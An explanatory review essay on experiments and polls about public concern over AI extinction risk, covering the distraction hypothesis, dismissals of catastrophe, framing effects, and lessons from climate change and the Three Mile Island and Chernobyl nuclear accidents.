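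Oddly, people also rated the impact of existential risks, such as human extinction, about the same as that of present benefits and present harms, such as biased software. They may have had trouble grasping the difference in size, as people did with the drowning birds. The rating scale also stops at ten, so someone who gives mass unemployment a nine can rate extinction only one point higher.

This difference between belief and worry limits what the experiments can show about the finite pool of worry. A reader could still believe that job losses are likely and serious but worry about extinction instead. To test for this, researchers would have to ask people how worried they are about each harm, and preferably ask again some weeks later.

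### Headlines about present harms

The same design can test the reverse effect, whether reading about present harms makes people less concerned about extinction, because one group read only about immediate risks. However, Hoes and Gilardi's article concentrates on the distraction hypothesis. It gives effect sizes only for the headlines about existential threats, and no figure for how the headlines about immediate risks affected beliefs about extinction.

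Reading about present harms may not affect worry about extinction in the same way that reading about extinction affects worry about present harms. An article about software that rejects qualified job applicants may make AI look too clumsy to threaten humanity. It may also make readers think that companies release systems they don't understand, which would make a catastrophe easier to believe in. If both reactions are common, they could cancel out on average. Messages that openly call catastrophe a fantasy could have a stronger effect than articles about present harms.

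In search data from Trippenbach and colleagues, interest in regulation rose after a teenager's suicide, while interest in extinction stayed very low. News of a present harm may make people want rules for AI without making them more curious about extinction, but this evidence is only suggestive, and searches can't show whether the news changed how likely people thought extinction was.

### What newspapers, funders and lawmakers attend to

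The experiments measured how people who take surveys online reacted to one short reading session. Their questions also reminded participants of present harms. Newspaper readers don't ordinarily get that reminder, so they may stop thinking about a harm once it drops out of the news. This happened with climate change during the pandemic, when people discussed it much less but rated it just as serious as before in surveys.

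*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI systems as if they were human, similarly accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's findings count against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but considers the effect on institutions an open question. It cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented social and environmental harms less visible.

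It is hard to measure whether worries about extinction and present harms compete. Suppose a newspaper publishes 100 articles about AI one year, 30 of them about present harms and five about extinction. The next year it publishes 300, with 75 about present harms and 60 about extinction. The number of articles about present harms has more than doubled, but their share has fallen from 30% to 25%. A critic could argue that extinction distracted from present harms, while an editor could argue that it brought new readers to the subject. Neither could prove it without knowing what the newspaper would have published without the extinction stories.

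Press coverage of AI did become more alarming after ChatGPT's release. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) used software to detect language about danger and found a statistically significant increase. References to "AI risks" that didn't explain what the risks were also became more common. The software detected words such as "safe" as well as "harm", so some of this language may have been reassuring. The count also doesn't separate extinction from other dangers.

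Present harms still seem to get a lot of news coverage. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared coverage in several countries with the academic papers behind a large catalogue of AI risks. Journalists emphasized tangible harms to society more than researchers did. Misuse by malicious people was the second most common kind of risk in the news and the third in the papers. Misinformation ranked seventh in the papers and higher in the news.

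Even people who are deeply worried about extinction have moved some of their attention towards nearer dangers. *From paperclips to bombs* analysed posts on LessWrong, an online forum whose members have long been interested in existential risk from AI. After ChatGPT came out, discussion shifted towards tangible risks. Most authors wrote about both kinds of risk, so the shift did not come from a split into rival camps.

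Competition for money is more plausible, because a foundation can't spend the same dollar twice. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) mentions more than $600 million that went to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against existential risk. Organisations that work on present harms have received far less, but their funding did not collapse after the warnings of 2023. In August that year, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. That was roughly four times as much per year as its 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's current problems. Groups working on present harms might still have received more if nobody had been talking about extinction.

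Policymakers have sometimes focused on extreme risks from AI and sometimes addressed present harms as well. Britain's international summit in November 2023 concentrated on the most extreme risks, and its organisers argued that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* also cites SB 1047, a bill aimed largely at existential risk, which California's legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued days before the summit, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangers from the most powerful systems.

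Extinction has hardly come up in American state governments. *Regulating AI* (2026) compared reports by state committees on AI with research papers on how people interact with computers. About 44% of the committee reports discussed misinformation, as did 46% of the papers. None of the reports discussed AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones, though 48% of the papers did. If these committees neglected other harms, attention to rogue AI wasn't the reason. However, committee reports are only a rough guide to what legislatures do, and the result can't be extended to Congress or other countries.

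*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps and argues that several are weak. In one version, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then draw attention away from present harms. But ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the talk of extinction. Even if the talk did attract investors, it wouldn't follow that anyone paid less attention to present harms. In another version, executives use extinction to change the subject. The paper responds that companies' public statements show plenty of concern about immediate harms, which can damage their brands. But public statements are weak evidence of what companies tell lawmakers in private, where the argument would matter most.

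Arvind Narayanan, who had made the distraction argument, said after the headline experiments came out that he had been wrong. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier, partly because of what he saw in politics. Campaigners against extinction and campaigners against present harms mostly refused to work together, but he thought each group had often benefited from the other's efforts, beginning with Biden's order.

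## Do claims of hype lower concern about catastrophe?

People who hear that AI might cause a catastrophe often also hear that it won't, or that they should worry about something else. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines did not include dismissals like these, so their experiments can't show how readers respond when someone openly tells them to stop worrying about extinction.

If these arguments work, claiming that catastrophic risk is overhyped should make people think catastrophe is less likely, while claiming that present harms should come first may lower only the priority people give to catastrophe. Many critics make both claims. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven calls talk of extinction "baseless speculation" and a "smokescreen" that hides more urgent problems.

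Dismissing the risk could also raise concern. Someone who has never thought about extinction from AI may start thinking about it after reading that it is a fantasy. Similarly, naming nuclear weapons seemed to make YouGov's respondents more concerned about the end of humanity.

### Why a rebuttal can cancel a warning

Most experiments on framing effects give each person one message. In 2007 the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman pointed out that people usually hear competing frames, meaning messages that stress opposite sides of a subject. They found that competing frames can cancel each other out, and that a frame's effect depended more on how convincing it was than on how often people read it.

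Zaller's model of opinion shows how this could work. Carol, the launderette owner, has accepted four worrying ideas about AI and two reassuring ones, so she sounds worried in 67% of interviews. A warning would give her a fifth worrying idea and raise this to 71% (5 ÷ 7). A dismissal would give her a third reassuring idea and lower it to 57% (4 ÷ 7). If she accepted both, she would sound worried 63% of the time (5 ÷ 8), close to where she started. The dismissal has the larger effect because she started with fewer reassuring ideas. If it also convinced her that the warning was wrong, she would drop the fifth worrying idea and sound worried 57% of the time, the same as if she had read only the dismissal.

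Exposure to competing frames seems to weaken framing effects. In *Real, but Limited*, Amsalem and Zoizner pooled 138 political experiments and found that framing had a medium-sized effect on attitudes, but a small one when people saw competing frames.

In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues tested competing frames about AI on 1,936 Americans from a probability panel in March 2020. Some participants read a sentence saying that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". Others read that it could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, and the rest read both sentences or neither. Everyone then answered questions about developing, funding and banning AI, which the researchers combined into a scale of support from 0 to 4.

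Support averaged 2.41 among people who read about danger, 2.59 among those who read about progress, 2.55 among those who read both and 2.50 among those who read neither. People who read both were close to those who read neither, as we would expect if the two sentences cancelled out. But only the difference between the danger and progress groups was statistically significant. A rough calculation from the published averages gives a p-value of about 0.02 for the difference between people who read only about danger and those who read both sentences, or about 0.1 after correcting for the six possible comparisons.

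The sentence about progress also doesn't dismiss the danger, since a person can believe both that AI will cure diseases and that it might later kill everyone. Bingaman and colleagues measured support for the technology, and someone could withdraw that support for reasons unrelated to extinction.

### Warnings with counterarguments attached

An informal survey by the research group AI Impacts came closer to testing rebuttals. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* reports that about 570 Americans estimated how likely very advanced AI was to make humanity go extinct or lose most of its power. Each then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their estimate again.

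AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes the argument that people will build AI systems that pursue goals on their own, but won't work out how to make those goals compatible with human welfare. These systems would be competent enough to gain power, so they would control the future in ways that are bad for people.

In the first of four rounds, participants also saw counterarguments listed below each argument. Afterwards, 21 people lowered their estimate, seven raised it and 12 gave the same answer as before. A sign test shows how surprising this split is. It ignores the 12 people who didn't move and treats the other 28 like coin tosses, equally likely to go up or down if the reading had no effect. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 21 to 7, in either direction, is

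2 × [C(28,0) + C(28,1) + … + C(28,7)] ÷ 2²⁸ = 2 × 1,683,218 ÷ 268,435,456 ≈ 0.013

where C(28,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of 28. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the fall.

The largest round had 500 participants and no counterarguments. 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points across the ten real arguments (the eleventh was a control). If about 100 people raised their estimate and 75 lowered it, the same test gives a probability of about 0.07. The evidence that the arguments raised estimates is therefore weaker than the evidence that estimates fell in the first round.

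AI Impacts thinks the counterarguments caused the fall. This is plausible, since responses moved upwards overall in both rounds without them, but comparing rounds is not a randomised test. Different people took part in each round, and the researchers removed the counterarguments only after seeing the first results. The two groups may therefore have differed in other ways, which a sign test can't correct for.

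The survey also had no group that gave two estimates without reading anything in between. Some people may have guessed too high at first and lowered their estimate after more thought.

Even if the counterarguments did cause the fall, people may just have agreed with whatever they read last. One reader of the results suggested adding a reply to each counterargument. If estimates then rose again, the order of the messages would matter more than it appeared to in the first round.

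#### What the answers were worth

The way people entered their answers made a big difference. Some typed a number, some moved a slider and others pressed a button for a range, such as 5–25%. The average first estimate was 24% and the median 11%, but people with buttons gave much lower estimates. Two of the buttons were "less than 1%" and "1–5%", which may have made low answers seem more normal. Sliders produced more changes in both directions, probably because people who meant to repeat their first answer found it hard to hit the same spot twice.

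The control argument was only that AI might contribute a lot to making music, though it appeared under the same introduction about a threat to humanity. It ranked third from last for raising estimates but third from top for being compelling. People may reasonably have been convinced that AI will change music without seeing this as a reason to fear extinction. So rating a message as compelling doesn't show that it changed anyone's mind about catastrophe. Many people in the first round lowered their estimates after calling the argument fairly compelling. One participant rated an argument four out of five and lowered their estimate from 26% to zero.

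The argument from expert opinion did worst. Participants read that experts put a substantial chance on extinction, with 5% as an example, but half of all participants had started at 11% or more, so the example was lower than their own estimate. According to AI Impacts, the median estimate in the larger survey of researchers behind the argument was between 5% and 10%, depending on the wording. A layperson who starts at 24% and moves towards the researchers' estimate becomes less worried without having been misled.

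### Whether calmer language calms people

Critics of hype often blame language that makes software sound human, such as saying that a chatbot "thinks". If this language inflates people's fears, removing it should reduce them. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on 815 Americans recruited through Prolific.

Four groups read seven or eight pages of neutral articles about either the models behind chatbots or the systems that recommend films and products. Half read a version that described the systems in human terms, and half read one that didn't. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Participants answered questions before and after reading, including whether people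 might become unable to turn off advanced AI.

The researchers compared the answers using Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. A Bayes factor of 3 in favour of no effect means the data were three times as probable if the language had no effect as they were if it had one. When the researchers combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 outcomes, including fear of losing control, and was inconclusive on the other.

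The result counts against the view that human-sounding words alone create fear. Emily Bender, one of the best-known critics of such words, also co-wrote an earlier study in which they did not affect how much people trusted AI. But using calmer wording is different from claiming that AI is overhyped. Both versions told readers that nobody fully understands these models, which is unsettling in any style. Telling readers that the models can't do what companies claim would have changed the content too.

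A fifth group of 97 people read three articles about severe dangers from AI. Afterwards, they viewed AI's effect on society much less favourably, so one reading session can change some opinions. The evidence on whether they became more afraid of losing control was inconclusive. They also became less confident that testing could make AI safe, but Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, which may explain part of the drop.

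### Why some people reject the extinction statement

Another way to find out which dismissals appeal to people is to ask those who already reject warnings why they do. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examined reactions to the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction. In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey, 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. For the new study, the organisation recruited 1,101 Americans through Prolific and sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed, each of which could contain several reasons.

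| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 people |
|---|---|
| Other priorities are more important | 36.0% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of causing harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

The most common reason resembles the present-harms-first claim, but the examples that Rethink Priorities quotes are mostly about climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and few mention biased software or lost jobs. These people were often comparing AI with other possible catastrophes. The statement prompted this comparison by listing AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Some, like the participant who wrote that AI is not "nuclear war bad", may have objected only to the comparison and still thought AI could be dangerous.

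Younger people were more likely to mention other priorities (43%, compared with 28% of older people). Rethink Priorities found this while looking through the data for differences between groups, so it needs to be confirmed in a larger sample.

Only 5% said that AI was incapable of causing harm, usually because it isn't intelligent or conscious enough. A larger group thought that it was not dangerous yet. One person doubted that extinction was close because Siri, Apple's voice assistant, couldn't reliably take down text messages. Such people don't need an expert to tell them that AI is overhyped, since they have already concluded this from using their own phones. They could change their minds as the technology improves, but people who think a machine can never want anything may not.

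These explanations are only a rough guide to what would change people's minds, because the sample was not weighted to match the population and people often don't know why they hold an opinion. If someone who dislikes alarming messages in general gives "not yet" as a reason, evidence of rapid progress may lead them to find a different reason.

### Agreement with a famous dismissal

The Institute for Family Studies, which opposes federal limits on state AI laws, tested reactions to a dismissal by Marc Andreessen and statements by four other public figures. For *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed nearly 6,200 Americans, many of them in six states with important elections or existing AI rules. They showed the quotations in random order without the speakers' names. The table gives the results for American voters, with a dash where the report's text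 gives no figure.

| Speaker | Main point of the quotation | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI must cultivate moral discernment | 60% | – |
| Senator Josh Hawley | AI works against working people and benefits a rich elite | 44% | – |
| Sam Altman | AI will improve lives by speeding up science | 38% | 18% |
| David Sacks | The United States should remove obstacles to AI companies | 35% | 21% |
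| Marc Andreessen | AI is a moral obligation, "far from a risk that we should fear" | 32% | 31% |

Andreessen's quotation had the least support. Removing his name let people judge the words without thinking about a billionaire investor. But the quotation makes several claims at once, including that AI may be the best thing civilisation has ever created. A voter who thinks the danger of extinction is negligible could still refuse to call AI a moral obligation. More than a third of voters neither agreed nor disagreed with the quotation.

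Andreessen thinks AI is extraordinarily powerful and good, not overhyped, so a poor result for his quotation is weak evidence of how people would react to Bender's view that chatbots are a parlour trick. The survey also measured whether people agreed with the quotation, not whether it changed their minds. A message can persuade people who don't fully agree with it, and Efendić and colleagues found that reading about a technology's benefits made it seem less risky. To find out whether the quotation reduces concern, Toscano and Stone would have had to show it to a random half of the sample and ask everyone how worried they were.

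### What climate researchers learned about dismissals

Researchers have tested dismissals of climate change much more thoroughly. Their interest comes partly from false balance, the practice of giving a small minority of scientists as much space as the large majority. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined 636 articles published in leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the views that humans were warming the climate and that the warming was natural.

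In 2017 the psychologist Sander van der Linden and his colleagues tested how people respond to conflicting claims about climate science. They asked 2,167 Americans to estimate the percentage of climate scientists who agree that humans are causing climate change. Some participants then read that 97% agree (a "consensus message"). Some read about a petition that claimed 31,000 scientists had found no convincing evidence of dangerous warming. Others read both, and two more groups read both but received a warning about misleading claims before they read about the petition. Everyone then gave a second estimate.

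| What people read | Change in estimated agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Consensus message | +20 |
| Petition | −9 |
| Consensus message, then petition | about 0 |
| Consensus message, general warning, then petition | +6 |
| Consensus message, detailed warning, then petition | +13 |

If the effects of the two messages had added up, people who read both should have raised their estimates by about 11 points. But their estimates hardly changed, so the petition lowered estimates more after a consensus message than it did alone. A dismissal of AI risk might likewise have little effect by itself but cancel the effect of a warning.

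The warnings are an example of inoculation, which exposes people to a weakened version of a misleading argument so that they can resist it later. The general warning told people that some politically motivated groups try to create doubt about the science. The detailed warning added that the petition included false names, such as those of Spice Girls members, and that very few of its signers were climate scientists. The detailed warning preserved about two thirds of the consensus message's effect, and the general warning about one third.

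A later study, published in 2023 by Tobia Spampatti and colleagues, was less encouraging. In it, 6,816 people in 12 countries read false or misleading claims about climate science and policy. The claims lowered belief in climate change by 0.16 standard deviations, where a standard deviation is the typical variation between individuals. Six kinds of inoculation gave almost no protection.

People's beliefs about what scientists think are also much easier to change than how much people worry. In a study published in 2024, Bojana Većkalov and colleagues tested messages about the scientific consensus on climate change on 10,527 people in 27 countries. The messages improved estimates of scientific agreement by 0.47 standard deviations, but worry about climate change rose by only 0.05, which could have been due to chance. A rebuttal that changed what people think AI researchers believe might therefore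 barely affect how much people worry about AI.

### How AI differs from climate change

Climate researchers can call the petition misleading because they know what most climate scientists think. AI experts have no consensus about catastrophe, so a message from a sceptical expert may give readers accurate information. Their disagreement seems hard to resolve by argument. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, AI experts who read articles about safety became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

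Suppose someone has heard only from researchers who expect a catastrophe and believes that nearly all experts agree with them. Learning about LeCun's view would correct that mistake. If the person became less worried as a result, it would be wrong to equate this with someone losing belief in climate change because of a fake list of scientists.

Giving both sides equal space can still mislead people about AI. A journalist who quotes Yampolskiy at 99% and LeCun at zero may leave readers thinking the typical expert's estimate is about 50%, but the median was 5% in the survey of machine learning researchers that Hoes and Gilardi cite. If the journalist quoted only LeCun, readers might conclude that experts consider the danger imaginary, when many give it at least a 10% chance. It would be more accurate to describe the whole range of estimates and how many experts hold each view.

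A sceptical message can be false even though experts disagree about catastrophe. The broad claim that AI is overhyped is now false because of AI's results in mathematics. If that claim lowered concern, it would do so by misinforming people, even if the danger later turned out to be small. A narrower message about unreliable products could be true and lower concern for a better reason.

Inoculation is also harder to use fairly with AI than with climate change, where researchers could at least base their warnings on an established fact about the petition. Telling people in advance that AI companies spread stories of extinction to sell their products might make them resist those companies' warnings, but it might also make them dismiss Hinton and other researchers who have nothing to sell. Someone on the other side could teach people to ignore honest scepticism by telling them that investors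 will call every danger hype.

### An experiment that would test dismissals directly

Searches turn up no large experiment that randomly assigned people to read a claim that AI is overhyped, or an explicit claim that catastrophe should come second to present harms, and then measured their concern about catastrophe. Such an experiment would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could randomly assign people to four groups that read a warning, a dismissal, both or neither. An unrelated text of the same length would replace each missing message, so that everyone spends about as long reading.

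The table shows invented average estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction this century.

| | No dismissal | Dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 24% | 22% |
| Warning | 28% | 24% |

In this example, the warning alone raises estimates by four points. The dismissal lowers them by two points among people who haven't read the warning and by four among those who have, which cancels the warning's effect. The AI Impacts survey could not separate these two effects because everyone in it read an argument before giving a second estimate.

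The experiment would need many participants because the effects may be small. A reasonable target is a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, somewhat smaller than the effect of misleading climate claims on belief. If estimates of extinction had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, this would be a difference of 2.5 points. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result if the effect is real. The number of people needed in each group is then approximately

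*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.1² = 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.01 ≈ 1,570

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Four groups would need about 6,280 people, which is fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their three studies combined.

That sample is large enough to compare any two groups. It is too small to show reliably whether a dismissal affects people who have read a warning differently from people who haven't, because that requires comparing two differences, each with its own random error. Detecting a gap of 0.1 standard deviations between the two effects would take about twice as many people, or 3,140 per group.

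The overhype claim and the present-harms-first claim also need separate texts. If a single article made both, researchers couldn't tell which one had worked. Testing each with and without a warning would take six groups, or about 9,420 people for the simpler comparisons. Researchers should ask separately about perceived likelihood, concern, salience and support for policies. Otherwise, if the present-harms-first message made catastrophe a lower priority without changing how likely people thought it was, researchers might conclude that the message had no effect. They should also ask what people think AI can do. If the overhype message doesn't change that, readers either ignored it or didn't believe it, and any fall in concern must have another cause.

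The articles should not name a famous author, at least at first, because readers might react to the person instead of the argument. Participants should type their estimates, since buttons showing low ranges may lead people to give lower ones. Half of those who read both messages should see the dismissal first, to check whether people just follow the last thing they read.

Finally, the researchers should repeat the questions about a month later, because the political statements tested by Battiston and colleagues no longer had a detectable effect on policy views after a couple of months. If 30% of participants didn't return, each group would have to start with about 2,240 people to keep the same statistical power.

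## What arguments, speakers and events do to concern

Nobody has run a large test of dismissals, but researchers have studied what might make people more concerned. They have varied the tone of a warning and the person who delivers it, and they have surveyed an audience before and after an hour of argument. Pollsters have also recorded how opinion changes after real accidents. Most of the evidence on accidents comes from nuclear power, where polls go back decades.

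### Frightening and hopeful warnings

When public debate about extinction from AI was still new, a master's student at the University of Oxford ran a survey experiment with 1,200 Americans, using some questions from 2023 polls. A control group read nothing, and everyone else read one of three articles. All three said that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe, through misuse or by getting out of control. One article focused on the danger, another focused on promising efforts to reduce it, and the third began with the danger and ended on hope.

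The frightening article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed one. On a seven-point scale of existential risk, 9% of the frightening article's readers chose the highest answer, compared with 2% of the control group. The frightening article also increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most. But readers found it less credible than the others, which weakened its effect.

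Tone made less difference to support for regulation. All three articles made people more willing to have a federal agency regulate AI, and the differences between their effects were too small to distinguish from chance. Support was slightly higher after the hopeful article, perhaps because its readers were more confident that regulation would work. Research on health campaigns has produced similar findings. In 2015 the psychologist Melanie Tannenbaum and her colleagues pooled 127 papers on frightening messages and found that such messages usually persuade people, especially when they also describe something people can do about the danger.

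The student used only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the articles could have caused the results. The conclusion that fear itself drove people's answers is weaker still, because the student randomized only which article each person read. Someone who already thought AI was dangerous may have felt more fear while reading and would have given a high risk rating anyway.

### An evening at Harvard

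A longer argument may affect concern more than a short article does. In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, and then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned him for about 35 minutes. Kestin raised counterarguments, such as that language models might understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions.

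Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked audience members to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. Of about 180 people who came, 129 answered before the event and 113 afterwards. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70% among the 89 people whom the researchers could match across both surveys.

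The medians make the change look bigger than it was. Participants chose from seven ranges, including 40–60% and 60–80%, and the researchers used the midpoint of each, so the median could only stay the same or jump by 20 points. The average rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people chose the same range both times.

Newcomers to the subject moved the most. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the arguments before.

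| How much people had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

These groups had given similar estimates before the talk. Zaller's model could explain why their estimates then diverged, since one more worrying idea has more effect on someone who has only a few. People who had read a lot had probably already come across most of Soares's arguments. The fall among experts means little because it comes from two people. The researchers also asked about familiarity only after the event, when people who had just changed their minds may have felt they had known very little before.

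Of the 35 people who changed their answers, 29 raised them, a split that would almost never happen by chance. Something about the evening probably raised estimates, but without a control group we can't tell what. Some people may have wanted to please a speaker who was still in the room, although the survey was anonymous. Others may have reconsidered a hasty first answer, as some participants in the AI Impacts survey may have done.

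The audience was also unusual. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the matched participants agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 poll. People who choose to attend a talk with that title may be more open to its argument than people who don't. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If none of them raised their estimates, the share of people who did falls from 33% to about 22% (29 of 129).

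Soares had an interest in showing that his talk worked, and a better study design would make that matter less. The organisers of an oversubscribed talk could assign seats by lottery and, a month later, survey both those who got seats and those who didn't. Any difference between the two groups would be an effect of the talk that had lasted a month.

### Whether it matters who is speaking

Soares is a campaigner, and the same arguments might have worked better or worse coming from someone else. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) compared two kinds of messenger in a preregistered experiment with 2,142 Americans. Participants read that AI helps save energy, read that it uses a huge amount of energy, or read no message. The researchers attributed each message to either a scientist or a news outlet.

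Everyone then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). The control group's average was 8.5, and the messages changed it by these amounts:

| Message | From a scientist | From a news outlet |
|---|---|---|
| AI saves energy | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI uses too much energy | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The content of the message changed opinions a good deal, but the messenger affected only one of the study's many outcomes, how much people wanted an AI-enabled fridge. With so many comparisons, that effect could easily be due to chance.

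The bad news about energy also made people more pessimistic about what AI would do to humanity in general, by 10.5 points. The good news had no clear effect on this. A message about one harm affected a much broader judgment, just as the newspaper reports of a stabbing made natural disasters seem more common.

People may still care who warns them about a catastrophe. In the study by Brodeur and colleagues, the news outlet reported scientists' findings, so both versions relied on scientists' authority. Neither messenger belonged to a political party or had anything to sell. Readers may also have known roughly how much electricity computers use, whereas someone who hears that AI could end humanity has little besides the speaker's reputation to go on.

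Speakers seem to affect opinion when people know who they are and what they want. In *What Moves Public Opinion?*, Page, Shapiro and Dempsey compared the content of American television news with changes in opinion from one survey to the next. News commentators and experts both strongly affected which policies people favoured. Popular presidents tended to move opinion towards their own position, but unpopular ones did not. Interest groups tended to move opinion away from what they were asking for.

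This was not an experiment, and the commentators may have been expressing a view that the public was already starting to adopt. Still, if the pattern holds for AI, how much a company head's warning affects people should depend on whether they see him as an expert or as someone lobbying for his business.

### Opinion before and after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident did no apparent damage to anyone's health, but it was front-page news for weeks. Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* compares more than 40 polls from the following months with earlier ones. In the polling firm Harris's surveys, this is how far supporters of building more nuclear plants outnumbered opponents:

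| When Harris asked | Supporters' lead, in points |
|---|---|
| Before the accident | 26 |
| Shortly after it | 1 |
| August 1979 | 19 |
| October–November 1979 | opponents ahead in two polls |
| January 1980 | 12 |

Support recovered as the accident left the news, then fell again when a presidential commission published its report in late October. People may have learned something new from the report, but it also put the accident back on television. Nine months after the meltdown, supporters had regained less than half of the lead they had lost.

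People's views on whether nuclear plants were safe barely changed after the Three Mile Island accident. In October 1978, 64% of Americans called them very or somewhat safe, and 67% did in the week after the accident. Fewer people chose "very safe", but the share who said "not so safe" rose by only two points. Resources suggests that the accident confirmed what people already thought. Supporters could say that the emergency systems had worked and nobody was hurt, and opponents could say that only luck had prevented a disaster.

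Americans' support for local nuclear plants appears to have fallen more before the Three Mile Island accident than after it. According to the Los Angeles Times (1994), 58% of Americans were willing to have a nuclear plant in their community in 1971, but only 28% were in 1980. A Harris poll in October 1978, five months before the accident, found 35% in favour of a local plant. If these polls are comparable, 23 points of the 30-point fall came before the accident.

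#### How the media made sense of the accident

The sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani tried to explain this history in a 1989 article on media coverage of nuclear power since 1945. They studied television news, news magazines, cartoons and opinion columns, and sorted what they found into "interpretive packages", each built around a central idea, or frame, for understanding what an event is about. In the early decades the dominant package was progress, and when a reactor near Detroit partly melted down in 1966, few journalists paid attention. By 1979 they had other packages to choose from, including one that presented nuclear power as a technology that had escaped human control and one that presented the companies running it as unaccountable to the public.

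These two packages dominated coverage after Three Mile Island, according to Big Think's *Going Nuclear*, and *Time* put the reactor on its cover with the words "Nuclear Nightmare". *The China Syndrome*, a film in which a company covers up a near-meltdown, had come out less than two weeks earlier and had given audiences a story to fit the accident into. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots* reports that the accident took up 40% of evening television news in its first week, and that officials made reassuring statements they soon had to withdraw.

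The idea of packages can explain why reassurance sometimes backfires. Mulder (2012), in *The dynamics of public opinion on nuclear power*, applies it to the Netherlands and argues that safety information people can't understand won't calm them, because they notice that safety is in question without taking in the details. A technical report proving that an AI system is under control might likewise remind readers that it could get out of control.

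However, a researcher who picks packages afterwards can nearly always find one that fits, and elite cues have the same weakness. Journalists may also have become more critical for the same reasons as the public, without either group influencing the other. The theory is most convincing in explaining why two similar accidents, 13 years apart, got such different receptions.

### Whether people reacted to Chernobyl's fallout

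The explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986 was a much worse accident. Because it exposed different countries to different amounts of radiation, researchers can check whether people reacted in proportion to the danger. Hohenemser and Renn, in *Shifting Public Perceptions of Nuclear Risk*, collected polls from 11 countries taken just before the accident, just after it and a year later.

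Opposition to nuclear power rose in every country surveyed after the Chernobyl accident. It rose by about 30 percentage points in Finland, Greece and Yugoslavia, by 12 in France and by six in the United States, which received almost no fallout. The increase in each country correlated at 0.82 with the average radiation dose there. A year later, almost half of the increase remained, and the correlation was still 0.79. Hohenemser and Renn call the public's response "surprisingly rational".

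The first correlation is based on only about ten countries, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.4 to 0.95, and the relationship may be much weaker than it appears. For example, Sweden's average dose was more than twice Greece's, yet opposition rose far more in Greece.

People also can't see or feel radiation, so they must have learned of it from others. Governments in heavily affected countries generally did more to protect their citizens, and people may have been responding to bans on milk and vegetables. These precautions didn't always match the danger. At one bridge over the Rhine, officials on the German side forbade children to play on the grass and nobody ate the lettuces, while officials on the French side declared very similar lettuces harmless. Following official advice is a sensible way to judge an invisible danger, but only if the officials are honest. In France,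 63% of people thought their government was not telling the truth.

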